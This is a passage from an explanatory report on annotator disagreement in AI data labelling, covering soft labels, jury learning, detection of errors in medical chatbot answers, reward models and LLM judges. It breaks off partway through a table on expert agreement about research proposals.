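The higher-scoring model flagged fewer of the hateful posts than the model trained on majority labels (60%, down from 69%), but more of the posts it flagged were hateful (59%, up from 50%). A platform that worries most about missing hate speech might prefer the model trained on majority labels. On a second dataset, which covered six emotions, separate outputs improved the scores for only two. After the researchers removed annotators who had given few labels, scores improved for four emotions, but the ranges of scores still largely overlapped.

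The design was more clearly useful for predicting where people would disagree. The spread of the 18 predicted labels, measured on a scale from 0 (unanimous) to 0.25 (an even split), averaged 0.049 when the model's answer was right and 0.170 when it was wrong. A platform could use the spread to decide which posts to send to a person.

### Choosing a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the person who deploys a classifier decide whose opinions it should follow. The method has four steps:

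1. A model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a comment, using the text, the annotator's identity and the groups they belong to.
2. A moderator fills twelve jury seats by characteristics such as gender, race and political affiliation.
3. Software draws annotators who fit the seats, predicts their ratings and averages them.
4. It repeats the draw many times and takes the median of the averages.

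The software can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict, which shows how much the verdict depends on who is asked.

On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, the model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that predicts the same rating for everyone. Compared with that classifier, the model reduced the error from 1.12 to 0.65 for Black annotators and from 0.83 to 0.62 for Asian annotators.

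A version given only annotators' groups had an error of 0.81, so group membership accounts for less than a third of the improvement. The rest comes from information about individual annotators. This is a weakness of filling seats by demographic group, since people in the same group can judge comments very differently.

Eighteen moderators from platforms such as Discord and Reddit designed juries for an imaginary site, and the researchers analysed sixteen of them. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the training data, and their verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 14% of comments. This difference doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. Some of it may come from using a different model, because the new model was more accurate even at predicting the average rating of the annotators who had labelled a comment. Each "vote" is also only a prediction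 about a real person, who never sees the new comment and might disagree with the prediction.

### Grouping annotators who agree

Modelling each annotator separately works poorly when some have labelled very little. In one set of Nigerian Pidgin posts, one of the 11 annotators labelled 46% of the posts and another only 4%. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) therefore groups annotators by how often they agree with each other. (This is a different paper from the one with the same title on language models' votes.)

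One method calculates kappa for each pair of annotators on the items both have labelled. A standard clustering algorithm then groups annotators with similar patterns of agreement, usually into three clusters. Each cluster votes on its own label for an item, and the model has one output per cluster. This needs no demographic information, but the number of clusters depends on how many labels each item has, not on how many distinct viewpoints there are.

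The researchers used 40 datasets, mostly in African languages, but only 15 had enough annotators to group. On these, the average macro-F1 was 52.7 with majority labels, 57.2 with one output per annotator and 64.1 with one per cluster. One output per cluster beat one per annotator on 11 of the 15. As in the study by Muscato and colleagues, some of the comparison models seem to have failed. On three datasets, the model trained on majority labels scored about the same as a model that always gives the most common label. Without those three, the clusters' lead over majority labels shrinks from 11.4 points to 5.8.

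All these scores measure how well the final answers match a majority vote, so they can't show whether the clusters preserve minority views. Plank found that most papers introducing methods for learning from disagreement also test them against a single label per item.

### Results from the competitions

The two competitions scored systems on how well they captured disagreement among annotators. In 2023, the top two systems were trained on soft labels, but so were some of the worst, which suggests that training details matter as much as the choice of labels.

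In 2025, systems also had to predict how each annotator would label each item. They did this well on natural language inference, where the same four people had labelled everything. The best system had an error rate of 12.4%, compared with 34.5% for a baseline that always guessed the most common label. Systems did badly on irony in online replies, which had 506 annotators. The best system's error rate was 28.9%, compared with 31.6% for the baseline, and no other team did significantly better than the baseline.

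With four annotators, a system has hundreds of examples of each person's judgments. The best systems on that task also used the annotators' written reasons, which would make the labels much easier to guess if systems had them for the test items too. Overall, the three highest-ranked systems all predicted the soft labels by first predicting individuals' judgments, so modelling individuals can help even when the goal is only to learn how opinion divides. However, every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show whether a system could predict the judgments of someone new.

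### Whether majority voting silences minorities

The moral case for keeping disagreement is that majority voting systematically overrides the same people. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) make this case in *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers from 2020 to 2025, where they call majority voting "a primary site of demographic discrimination". They argue that people's experiences affect what they consider toxic or unsafe, and that annotator pools contain few people from marginalised groups. Voting therefore records the majority's experience as fact. A model trained on these labels then looks accurate, because the test labels come from the same kind of vote.

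One dataset in the 2023 competition contains 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration, labelled for hate speech by three Muslim immigrants to the UK and three other people. Whenever the two groups completely disagreed, the immigrants saw hate and the others did not. The competition's organisers broke these ties at random, but with one more annotator who judged like the second group, a majority vote would have overruled the immigrants every time. Six people can't represent two populations, but a disagreement that always runs in the same direction isn't random noise. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) also cites a 2021 study in which merged labels agreed disproportionately with white annotators.

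Much of the rest is argument. Munir and colleagues sorted papers into themes and placed 21 under majority voting as discrimination. They did not combine the papers' results or estimate how often voting overrides a minority. They did count where studies were set, and found that 73% focused on the Global North, but this figure reflects researchers' attention, not the effect of voting.

One of their main claims also goes beyond its evidence. They say that voting typically defaults to a Western, white and male perspective, and cite *Jury Learning*. In that study, the standard classifier predicted women's ratings better than men's (errors of 0.86 and 0.94) and Asian annotators' ratings slightly better than white annotators', but it did much worse for Black annotators. The data support the narrower claim that merged labels can serve a particular group badly, so a project has to check which group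 that is.

Soft labels don't solve this problem by themselves. A group that makes up 5% of annotators can contribute at most about 5% of the average soft label. Fleisig and colleagues point out that American workers on Mechanical Turk are younger and more often white than the US population, so a distribution of their labels describes the workers rather than the public.

### Objections to keeping every label

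Raw distributions preserve mistakes along with valid opinions. If two of three doctors overlook a tiny lesion in a photograph of an eye, the soft label is 67% "healthy", and a model that learned to reproduce it would repeat the doctors' mistake. Oortwijn and colleagues, who want annotators to reach consensus, would say that most disagreement should prompt a project to fix its instructions. This is a strong argument for questions with a correct answer.

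Small samples are another problem. If the public splits 60 to 40 on an item, three annotators will all give the same answer 28% of the time, which hides the disagreement completely. Five annotators will produce a majority for the less popular answer 32% of the time. Estimating the split to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 90 annotators. Training can tolerate some of this noise because it averages out over many similar items, but a soft label from three people is a poor standard for judging a prediction on any one item.

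Some decisions also need a single answer. For example, a platform has to either remove a comment or leave it up. But a single label can be close to arbitrary. On the most divided items in the 2023 competition, labels from 14 of the best systems differed from the majority label 46% of the time, which is little better than chance. With a distribution, the platform still has to decide, but it can state its rule openly, such as removing a comment if 30% of the people it targets would find it hateful.

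Fleisig and colleagues are sympathetic to perspectivism, but they identify several assumptions that its supporters have not settled:

- **Demographics explain disagreement.** The studies they cite are mixed. In one on hate speech, race helped to predict people's labels but gender and education did not. How much people used social media, and whether they considered toxic content a problem, helped a great deal.
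- **Everyone's view should count.** They recommend deciding this for each task. Only people with medical training should label medical data, but all members of a community should have a say in its rules.
- **The limits of valid disagreement are obvious.** Someone could reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". The limits are much harder to set for hate speech, and projects often leave them unstated.
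- **Personalised models avoid the problem.** A model that adapts to each user doesn't need to settle on one view, but someone still has to decide when it should adapt. It could, for instance, reinforce a user's false beliefs.

### Removing errors first

One compromise is to remove the errors and keep the disagreement that remains. The VariErr procedure allows this by having annotators withdraw labels they no longer support. Before such a review, both the item about newspaper preprints and the remark about the agent look ambiguous. Afterwards, the newspaper item has only one label left, while removing one mistaken "yes" from the remark's ten labels changes its split only from 60/40 to 67/33.

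This answers the strongest objection to soft labels without returning to majority voting. It also partly satisfies those who favour consensus, because slips and misread instructions no longer count as opinions.

The filter must not treat disagreement itself as evidence of error, or it will remove the minority views it is supposed to protect. Fleisig and colleagues suggest testing annotators before the main task and checking whether they agree with their own earlier labels. They also describe a dataset whose builders included items on which no reasonable person would disagree. Someone with an unusual but consistent standard of offensiveness can pass all of these checks, while a person who clicks at random will probably fail. The checks can still miss an attentive annotator's misreading of a single item, so finding such mistakes still requires annotators to write down their reasons.

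Filtering also leaves fewer labels per item, which makes the remaining shares less precise. The cleaned labels may also be worse for predicting how an unfiltered crowd will vote, as Zuo and colleagues found. A project can avoid choosing between filtered and unfiltered labels by publishing every original label and marking those that annotators later withdrew.

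## Finding factual errors in chatbot answers

When annotators disagree about whether a chatbot answer contains a factual error, it is often because one of them noticed something the others missed. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot telling a parent that "Crohn's disease or ulcerative colitis" can lead to greasy stools. Crohn's disease can, because it may stop the body from absorbing fat, but ulcerative colitis usually doesn't, because it affects only the colon and the body absorbs fat earlier in digestion. A doctor who reviewed this passage noticed the error only after reading a language model's comment about it.

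Annotators who check a chatbot's answer for factual errors have to find the errors as well as judge them. In a long medical answer, they first have to notice which claim is suspect, whereas someone judging whether a comment is offensive only has to form an opinion about it. Annotators record "no error" both when they overlook an error and when they check every claim and find nothing wrong. Several people agreeing on "no error" is therefore weak evidence that the answer has none.

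### Why most annotators can miss the same error

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed the target 7% of the time when it was present in half of the trials, and 30% of the time when it was present in only 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, so experience doesn't prevent it. These are visual tasks, but someone reading a long, mostly correct answer is in a similar position.

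Translators also overlook errors in text. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to mark errors in machine translations and later to review existing marks, without telling them whose marks these were. Translators who got their own marks back deleted 10% to 11% of them but added 30% to 41% more. The second look helped the translators because they could recognise an error once they noticed it, whereas it had not helped the crowdworkers who couldn't tell similar birds apart.

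Majority voting works badly when most annotators miss most errors. Suppose each annotator independently notices 20% of the errors and never flags a correct passage.

| Annotators | Errors that at least one flags | Errors that a majority flags | Errors that all flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 5.8% | 0.03% |

Adding annotators makes the majority vote worse, even though the group as a whole finds more errors. Accepting every flag would record all of these errors, but real annotators also raise false alarms, so someone has to review what they flag.

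### Errors in medical answers

Cecil and Freedman collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. They had told the chatbot to insert a factual error in 140 of these answers. Software split the answers into sections at line breaks. Twenty annotators (medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers) then marked sections that contained errors, including misleading statements about certainty, risk or urgency.

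The main analysis covers 1,741 sections that at least two people annotated and everyone agreed made a claim. Pairs of annotators gave the same label 85% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.15, partly because "error" was a rare label. The annotators unanimously passed 1,333 sections, unanimously marked six as containing an error, and disagreed on the other 402.

GPT-5 then served as an LLM judge and looked for errors in the same sections and in others that only one person had annotated. This produced a pool of 834 sections for adjudication:

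- 402 on which the annotators disagreed
- 389 that only the LLM judge had flagged
- 8 that annotators had flagged but the judge had not
- 35 from answers that were supposed to contain an inserted error, which neither the annotators nor the judge had found

A medical expert and a fact-checker each reviewed every section in the pool, along with comments from whoever had flagged it. The medical experts, recruited as general practitioners, relied on their own knowledge, while the fact-checkers had to look for a trustworthy source. The experts found errors in 692 sections (83%) and the fact-checkers in 596 (71%).

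In the table, precision is the share of flagged sections that contain an error according to the reference labels, and recall is the share of errors in the reference labels that the annotator or judge flagged.

| Reference labels | Individual annotators: precision | Individual annotators: recall | LLM judge: precision | LLM judge: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' unanimous labels only | n/a | n/a | 2% | 83% |
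| With the medical experts' decisions | 87% | 21% | 90% | 71% |
| With the fact-checkers' decisions | 75% | 20% | 90% | 80% |

When an annotator flagged a section, the adjudicators usually agreed, but each annotator found only about a fifth of the errors. Judged by the medical experts' decisions, the share of errors found was 37% for AI researchers, 22% for students and only 12% for medical professionals. The researchers and students had to consult at least one source per answer, but the professionals didn't have to. The groups labelled different sections, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that looking things up matters more than medical training.

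Annotators had also rated each answer's overall accuracy on a three-point scale. These ratings were only weakly related to the share of sections with errors (a correlation of −0.39). Most answers with at least three sections and the highest possible average rating contained at least one section with an error. A project that collects only an overall score will therefore miss many errors.

### How incomplete labels make a good detector look useless

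Measured against the annotators' unanimous labels, the LLM judge found five of the six errors, but its precision of 2% implies that it flagged roughly 250 sections, almost all of which every annotator had passed. A developer with no other labels would have concluded that the judge raised far too many false alarms.

Even a perfect detector can score this badly. Suppose 300 of 1,000 sections contain an error and three annotators each notice 20% of the errors, as in the earlier example. They will unanimously flag about 2 of the 300 and unanimously pass about 154. A detector that flags exactly the 300 sections with errors then has a precision of 1.5% on the sections where the annotators agree.

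The judge's measured precision rose to 90% because adjudicators found errors in many sections that the annotators had unanimously passed, and because the new reference labels also covered the sections where annotators had disagreed.

The 90% precision is probably somewhat too high, because the adjudicators had reviewed everything this run of the judge flagged. When Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 again with the same instructions, its precision was typically 81% to 82%. Some of the new flags were on sections that no adjudicator had seen. Those sections counted as correct by default, so flags on them counted as mistakes. The lower precision may therefore reflect gaps in the reference labels more than actual mistakes by the model.

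Pooling, a method from the evaluation of search engines, means collecting candidates from several sources and reviewing only those. Nobody can judge every document in a large collection, so people judge the ones that the competing systems retrieve. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues explain in *Bias and the Limits of Pooling for Large Collections* that evaluators then assume all other documents are irrelevant, and that a pool of fixed size covers a smaller share of the documents as the collection grows. According to a summary from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, later checks found relevant documents that the pool had missed, but no harm to systems that had not contributed to it. The medical pool was less neutral, perhaps because its candidates came from only one language model.

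### How far to trust the adjudicators

The adjudicators often disagreed. Two medical experts reviewed 114 of the sections and agreed on 81% of them, with an alpha of 0.05. Pairs of fact-checkers agreed on 67% of 203 sections, with an alpha of about 0.15. Alpha is low partly because most sections in the pool contained errors, but 67% is also poor raw agreement for a choice between two labels.

The comments influenced the medical experts. They initially found an error 65% of the time. When they saw no error or said they needed to do research, they were then asked how they would judge the section "assuming the comments are correct", which raised the share of error judgments to 85%. All but two of the sections they had said they could not judge without research ended up with an error label. Nearly a quarter of the experts' error judgments therefore depend on comments they had been told to assume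 were correct.

Riley and colleagues measured this kind of deference directly by adding false error marks to one document in each of two language pairs. Reviewers left 13% of the false marks unchanged in one pair and 25% in the other, and one reviewer left 79% unchanged.

The fact-checkers' results are better evidence that annotators miss errors, because the fact-checkers had to look for a source. The annotators' recall, measured against the fact-checkers' decisions, was also about 20%. But the fact-checkers could treat a lack of evidence as a sign that the chatbot had made something up. One answer included the claim that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne disease, can cause lasting fatigue and dizziness. A fact-checker called this a fabrication and cited a hospital page about the disease's usual symptoms, while a medical expert accepted the claim. A list of usual symptoms provides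 little information about long-term complications, so it doesn't show that the claim is false.

Adjudicators can also agree on a label for different reasons. One section said people with cystic fibrosis typically need 200–300% of the standard calorie intake. The fact-checker found a hospital leaflet saying that many teenagers with the disease need 30–50% more calories than others, while the medical expert thought many children do need two to three times as much. Both marked the section as a major error because it also contained other mistakes. Labelling individual claims would have revealed their disagreement.

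The annotators were also not asked to look for some of the errors they missed. They did not have to verify references, whereas the medical experts were told to count an incorrect or non-existent publication as a minor error. Comments about citations appeared on 21% of the sections the experts labelled as errors. But the missed errors were not all technicalities, since 35% of the experts' initial judgments reported an error serious enough to hinder a patient's actions or understanding.

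Cecil and Freedman found a similar pattern in MedExpert, another dataset of medical chatbot answers. They gave medical experts 124 sections on which the LLM judge disagreed with the existing human labels. The judge had flagged 65 sections that the dataset treated as correct, and the experts found errors in 51 of them (78%). The judge had passed the other 59, where the dataset recorded errors, and the experts confirmed errors in 32 of those sections.

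Some of the new errors would probably not have counted under MedExpert's own guidelines, which focus on clinical harm. One concerned the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, a prenatal test. But another, about how much bleeding is normal after the test, could affect a patient's safety.

A model's suggestions are also useful when annotators can check claims against a fixed text. For *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), people reviewed errors proposed by a language model, which raised the number of recorded errors from 1,627 to 2,131. Kappa was 0.73 on 150 examples that two people annotated. Agreement may have been higher than in the medical study because everyone used the same evidence, although the medical study's sections were also chosen because they were disputed.

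### When the model corrects the answer key

Experts who write reference answers make mistakes too, and a strong model can expose them. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most with numerical answers that are hard to guess. They first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. The experts who had supplied those problems then rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors. After the corrections, all of those answers were right, and the model's final score was 49 out of 50.

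*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* reports a larger audit of six benchmarks. Of 308 cases that experts classified, 194 came from a faulty question or reference solution, 95 from a grader that rejected a correct answer, and 19 from a mistake by the model. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), which equals the reference solution of √6P/18, but the grading software marked it wrong. Another question did not specify which of two conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

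On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used benchmark, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the experts removed flawed questions. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because only 116 of the original 202 questions remained. For four of the six benchmarks, the experts reviewed only questions on which every attempt by the model had been marked wrong, so they would have missed any mistake that the model shared with the reference solution.

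Two people are less likely to make the same mistake on a hard calculation than on a yes-or-no label. Both can answer "no error" without checking anything, but a model and an expert who independently reach the same unusual number are probably both right. However, Chandra and colleagues note that some experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, so their solutions may not have been independent and could contain the same mistakes as a model's.

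### Why reviewing only the disagreements is misleading

The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, warned against this practice in 2007 guidance. In its example, a new test and an imperfect older one give the same result for 211 of 220 people and different results for 9. A definitive check of those nine shows that the new test was right about eight. If researchers correct the older test's results for only those nine people, the new test appears to detect 45 of 46 cases of the disease, or 98%. It actually detects 44 of 51, or 86%, because both tests missed the same six cases and wrongly identified one healthy person as ill.

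Correcting labels in this way can only increase agreement, because nobody rechecks the cases where the labels already agree. The FDA points out that even settling the disputed cases with a coin flip would make the new test look better. It recommends checking at least some of the cases on which the two tests agree.

The same problem affects *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, in which people re-examined disputed error labels on news summaries. When both language models disagreed with the original label, the reviewers sided with the models in 71% of cases on one dataset and 87% on the other. This suggests that many of the original labels were wrong, although the reviewers had seen the models' reasons. Agreement among the label and the two models also rose, by 6.4 percentage points on the first dataset, but it could not have fallen.

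### A procedure for checkable claims

These results favour collecting suspected errors from as many sources as possible and having people check them against evidence:

1. Several annotators and language models from different developers list suspect claims and give a reason for each. One flag is enough to send a claim to review.
2. The project adds a random sample of claims that nobody flagged, and some correct claims with false but plausible objections. The false objections show how readily adjudicators defer to comments.
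3. An adjudicator looks for a reliable source and records a judgment before seeing the comments, then reads them without knowing who wrote them and records any change.
4. When a new detector flags a claim that nobody has reviewed, an adjudicator checks it before the project scores the detector.

With the random sample, a project can estimate how many errors everyone missed. In the medical study, about 1,300 sections with claims never went to an adjudicator. If a project checked 200 of these at random and found errors in 10, it would estimate that about 65 of the 1,300 sections contain errors, with a plausible range of 35 to 120.

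Adjudication is the expensive part. Cecil and Freedman paid medical experts $130 an hour and fact-checkers about $30. A project could have fact-checkers find the evidence and ask experts only about claims that require clinical judgment. Starting from errors suggested by a model saves little time by itself. In the study by Riley and colleagues, translators who reviewed automatic error marks were only 2% to 12% faster than when they started from scratch, because they still had to look for errors the software had missed.

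Some claims remain unsettled even after a careful search. One chatbot said the flu virus can survive on surfaces for up to 48 hours, but reliable medical sources give different limits. Cecil and Freedman's annotators had a separate label for such disputes. A project that keeps this label in its reference data can avoid penalising a detector for taking either side.

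## Judging open-ended answers when several are acceptable

Chatbots also write advice, summaries and stories, tasks that rarely have one correct answer. Developers usually evaluate the results by asking annotators to rate an answer on a scale or choose the better of two. A single label then has to capture whether an answer is acceptable, which answer people prefer, and who those people are.

### What a vote of six to four can mean

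Suppose a user has slept badly since starting an antidepressant and asks a chatbot what to do. Ten annotators compare two answers, A and B, and six prefer A. In one case, both answers suggest asking a doctor whether to take the tablet in the morning, and A is shorter. In the other, A suggests skipping the tablet for a few days, and the other four annotators reject it because stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms.

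| | Both answers are safe | A may be harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer A / prefer B | 6 / 4 | 6 / 4 |
| Find A acceptable | 10 | 6 |
| Find B acceptable | 9 | 10 |
| Majority label | A is better | A is better |

Annotators might split 60/40 in favor of answer A over answer B. If both answers are safe, the developer can use either. If some annotators object that A may be harmful, someone should check the objection before anyone counts votes, because a chatbot trained to imitate A could hurt people. A soft label doesn't distinguish these cases, since it is 60/40 in both. People can also prefer A to B and still think both are bad.

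The vote also depends on who the annotators are. One prompt in *Diverging Preferences* asks for an explanation of Schrödinger's cat. One answer discusses the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, while the other covers only the theory's absurd consequences. If six annotators are beginners and four study physics, the simpler answer may win six to four, but it would probably lose on a website for physics students. Bachmann and colleagues point out that the people affected by labels are usually not the people who provide them. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that if users need to agree with a model's decisions, developers should train and test it on data that represent those users' preferences.

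### Why people prefer different answers

*Diverging Preferences* analyses MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which contain 10,000 and 12,000 pairs of chatbot answers, mostly to real users' requests. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These figures leave out pairs on which no annotator had more than a slight preference. The researchers also looked for the causes of the disagreements, and a pair could have several.

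| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Whether the answer is safe | 16% | 0% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |

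The percentages are rough, because they come from small samples and the researchers agreed only moderately on the causes (kappa was about 0.58). The last row covers the chatbot's mistakes, which some annotators may have missed or considered minor. Most of the other causes are reasons to prefer one answer without rejecting the other, with safety the clearest exception.

Developers use comparisons like these to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then train a chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The usual design, called Bradley-Terry, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

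chance that someone prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A's score − B's score)))

If six of ten people prefer answer A to answer B, a difference of 0.41 between the answers' scores fits the votes. But if the project records only that A won, training keeps increasing the difference. At a difference of 3, the model predicts that 95% of people prefer A.

In the study's experiments, a model trained on merged HelpSteer2 ratings scored its preferred answer an average of 1.57 points above the other when annotators agreed on a winner, and still 1.22 points above it when they disagreed. Training on every annotator's label instead didn't solve this problem. Disputed pairs should have small score differences, but using those differences to identify disputed pairs gave an AUC between 0.40 and 0.49 for all the standard models tested, slightly worse than guessing.

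The researchers' alternative predicts a mean and a variance for each answer's score. Suppose A's mean is one point higher than B's, and a difference of less than half a point counts as a tie. The variance then determines how much disagreement the model predicts:

| Standard deviation of the difference | Prefer A | Tie | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 17% | 23% |

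This model predicted preferences about as accurately as the standard ones, and its AUC for finding disputed pairs was 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A related model that predicts the whole distribution of ratings reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Even that model would rank an agreed pair as more divisive than a disputed one about a third of the time.

LLM judges also pick winners when people disagree. Using a popular benchmark's prompt, one judge chose a winner on 74% of the disputed pairs in MultiPref and on 73% of the pairs where annotators shared a preference. When annotators disagreed about whether the chatbot should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. For unclear requests, answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.5 out of 10, while answers that asked the user to clarify averaged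 6.9. A developer who trains a chatbot to ask for clarification will therefore get lower scores for a reasonable policy.

*Diverging Preferences* proposes removing divisive prompts from benchmarks that use LLM judges. The researchers used their reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, one such benchmark. On 21 of these, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred the complying answer every time.

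Removing these prompts makes the remaining scores fairer, but the benchmark no longer tests when a chatbot should refuse. Developers could instead keep the prompts and ask annotators whether each answer is acceptable. A polite refusal and a careful answer could then both pass.

### Asking for every reasonable rating

An annotator may also consider more than one rating reasonable for a single answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this "rating indeterminacy" in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most projects force annotators to choose one rating. The alternative is to ask for a response set, which contains every rating the annotator considers reasonable.

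Suppose ten annotators say whether a chatbot's reply is toxic. The same forced vote can come from very different opinions:

| | Annotators are sure | Annotators are torn |
|---|---|---|
| Consider only "toxic" reasonable | 4 | 0 |
| Consider only "not toxic" reasonable | 6 | 2 |
| Consider both reasonable | 0 | 8 |
| Forced vote, if those who are torn split evenly | 4 to 6 | 4 to 6 |
| Share who accept "toxic" | 40% | 80% |
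| Share who accept "not toxic" | 60% | 100% |

A cautious platform might remove any reply that at least half of the annotators could reasonably call toxic. When most annotators vote "not toxic," it would keep the reply if they were sure and remove it if they were torn, but it can't tell which from forced votes. Guerdan and colleagues proved that, under their model of how people choose, forced votes reveal the sets of answers annotators find reasonable only if there is an option for every possible set. For a yes-or-no question, this means adding "maybe" and telling annotators to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

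This affects the choice of an LLM judge, because a model may choose among acceptable ratings differently from people. Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting response sets from both, calculating the share of sets that include each rating, and adding up the squared differences. Suppose a judge accepts only one rating each time it rates the reply, choosing "toxic" 40% of the time and "not toxic" 60%. It matches the annotators' forced vote perfectly, but 80% of their response sets include "toxic" and all include "not toxic", so its error is (0.8 − 0.4)² + (1.0 − 0.6)² = 0.32.

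Guerdan and colleagues tested this on 11 rating tasks, including the relevance, fluency and toxicity of texts, with nine commercial language models as judges. They found that the judges that looked best on forced votes performed up to 31% worse on the eventual task than those chosen using response sets. In an earlier version of the study, which had eight judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first for toxicity on forced votes and Mistral Small ranked second to last. With response sets, Mistral Small ranked first.

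However, the researchers simulated the human response sets in these experiments, because the existing datasets contained only forced votes. They assumed that a fixed share of the people who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". They varied this share over the range they had measured in the language models, which was about 10% to 53% for fluency. The experiments therefore show that rankings can change a lot if people often find more than one answer acceptable, but they don't show how often real annotators do.

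A project could find this out with fairly little annotation. In the simulations, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items was enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets. However, annotators may need more time to consider every option.

In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) allow for several valid labels without asking annotators new questions. Five people label each item, and a model's label counts as correct if at least two of them chose it. This is easy to apply to existing data, but if there are only two possible labels and people split three to two, either label counts as correct.

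Even with response sets, acceptability and preference need separate questions. In a comparison, the possible labels are "A wins", "B wins" and "tie". An annotator who finds both answers acceptable may still think "A wins" is the only reasonable verdict, so their response set would contain only that label.

### How precise the instructions should be

Guerdan and colleagues recommend telling annotators what to do when they are torn. Kraus and Kroll warn against going much further and trying to define a vague concept completely. They cite a UCLA project that sorted television programmes by violence and aimed for high agreement. Its scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The annotators were consistent, but few viewers would have agreed with them.

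Kraus and Kroll distinguish three kinds of task:

- **Observable facts**, such as how often a name appears in a document. Disagreement means that someone made a mistake.
- **Patterns that guidelines can describe**, such as what a photograph shows. Some disagreement is reasonable because some photographs are ambiguous.
- **Judgments that draw on people's own beliefs and experience**, such as whether a remark is sexist. Disagreement is part of the result, and projects should preserve it.

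For judgments of the last kind, they recommend relying on people's ordinary understanding of a concept, after practice rounds and a pilot study to remove confusion about the task itself. Oortwijn and colleagues instead hold that a project should revise its instructions until annotators agree. Each approach can suit different parts of the same evaluation. A rule that a summary must not exceed 100 words can be exact, but a long list of rules for what makes a summary "engaging" may only teach annotators to repeat the project's taste.

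Many answers involve all three kinds of question, so it makes sense to ask them separately. For example, annotators can count the words in a meeting summary, check whether it covers the main decision, and say whether they would want to read it. An overall score from 1 to 5 wouldn't show which of these they disagreed about.

### Physicians applying the same criteria

HealthBench, a benchmark for medical chatbot answers, divides the judgment into written criteria, which may concern emergency referrals, hedging or asking for missing context. Physicians decide whether one answer meets a criterion, rather than choosing the better of two answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians, covering 34 criteria.

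The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, where a case is one answer judged against one criterion. Most cases had two physicians, and overall, physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. At that rate, two people would agree by chance on 0.77² + 0.23² = 64.6% of cases, which makes kappa about 0.36. Even experts therefore still disagree often when they judge answers against specific criteria instead of comparing them.

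An LLM judge agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another. That makes the judge a reasonable substitute for one physician, but it doesn't show that the judge or the physician is right.

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for what the disputed cases had in common and found little. Consistently strict or lenient physicians explained little of the disagreement, since removing the votes of seven outliers lowered it by only 0.06 percentage points. No medical specialty differed significantly from any other. The length of the answer, the wording of the criterion and similar features predicted disagreement with an AUC of only 0.58. A project team probably has to collect some labels before it can tell which answers need more annotators.

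They attribute 81.8% of the variation in the labels to the individual case, but this figure overstates the disagreement because it also includes differences between good and bad answers that physicians agree on. For yes-or-no labels, the variance due to disagreement is half the rate at which two people differ. Here that variance is about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18, or roughly 60%.

When a user's question lacked context or was ambiguous, the odds of disagreement were about 2.6 times as high as when there was no uncertainty. When the medical evidence itself was uncertain, the odds were no higher. Adding details such as a patient's age or current medication to a test question might therefore reduce disagreement, although this kind of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation. Adding these details would also change what the question tests, because real users often leave them out and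 a good chatbot should ask for them.

### Experts judging research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten experienced researchers in AI safety judge research proposals on the subject, written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers first scored each group of three proposals alone, from 1 to 5, and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

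Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, so nobody could raise agreement just by deferring to their partner.

| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
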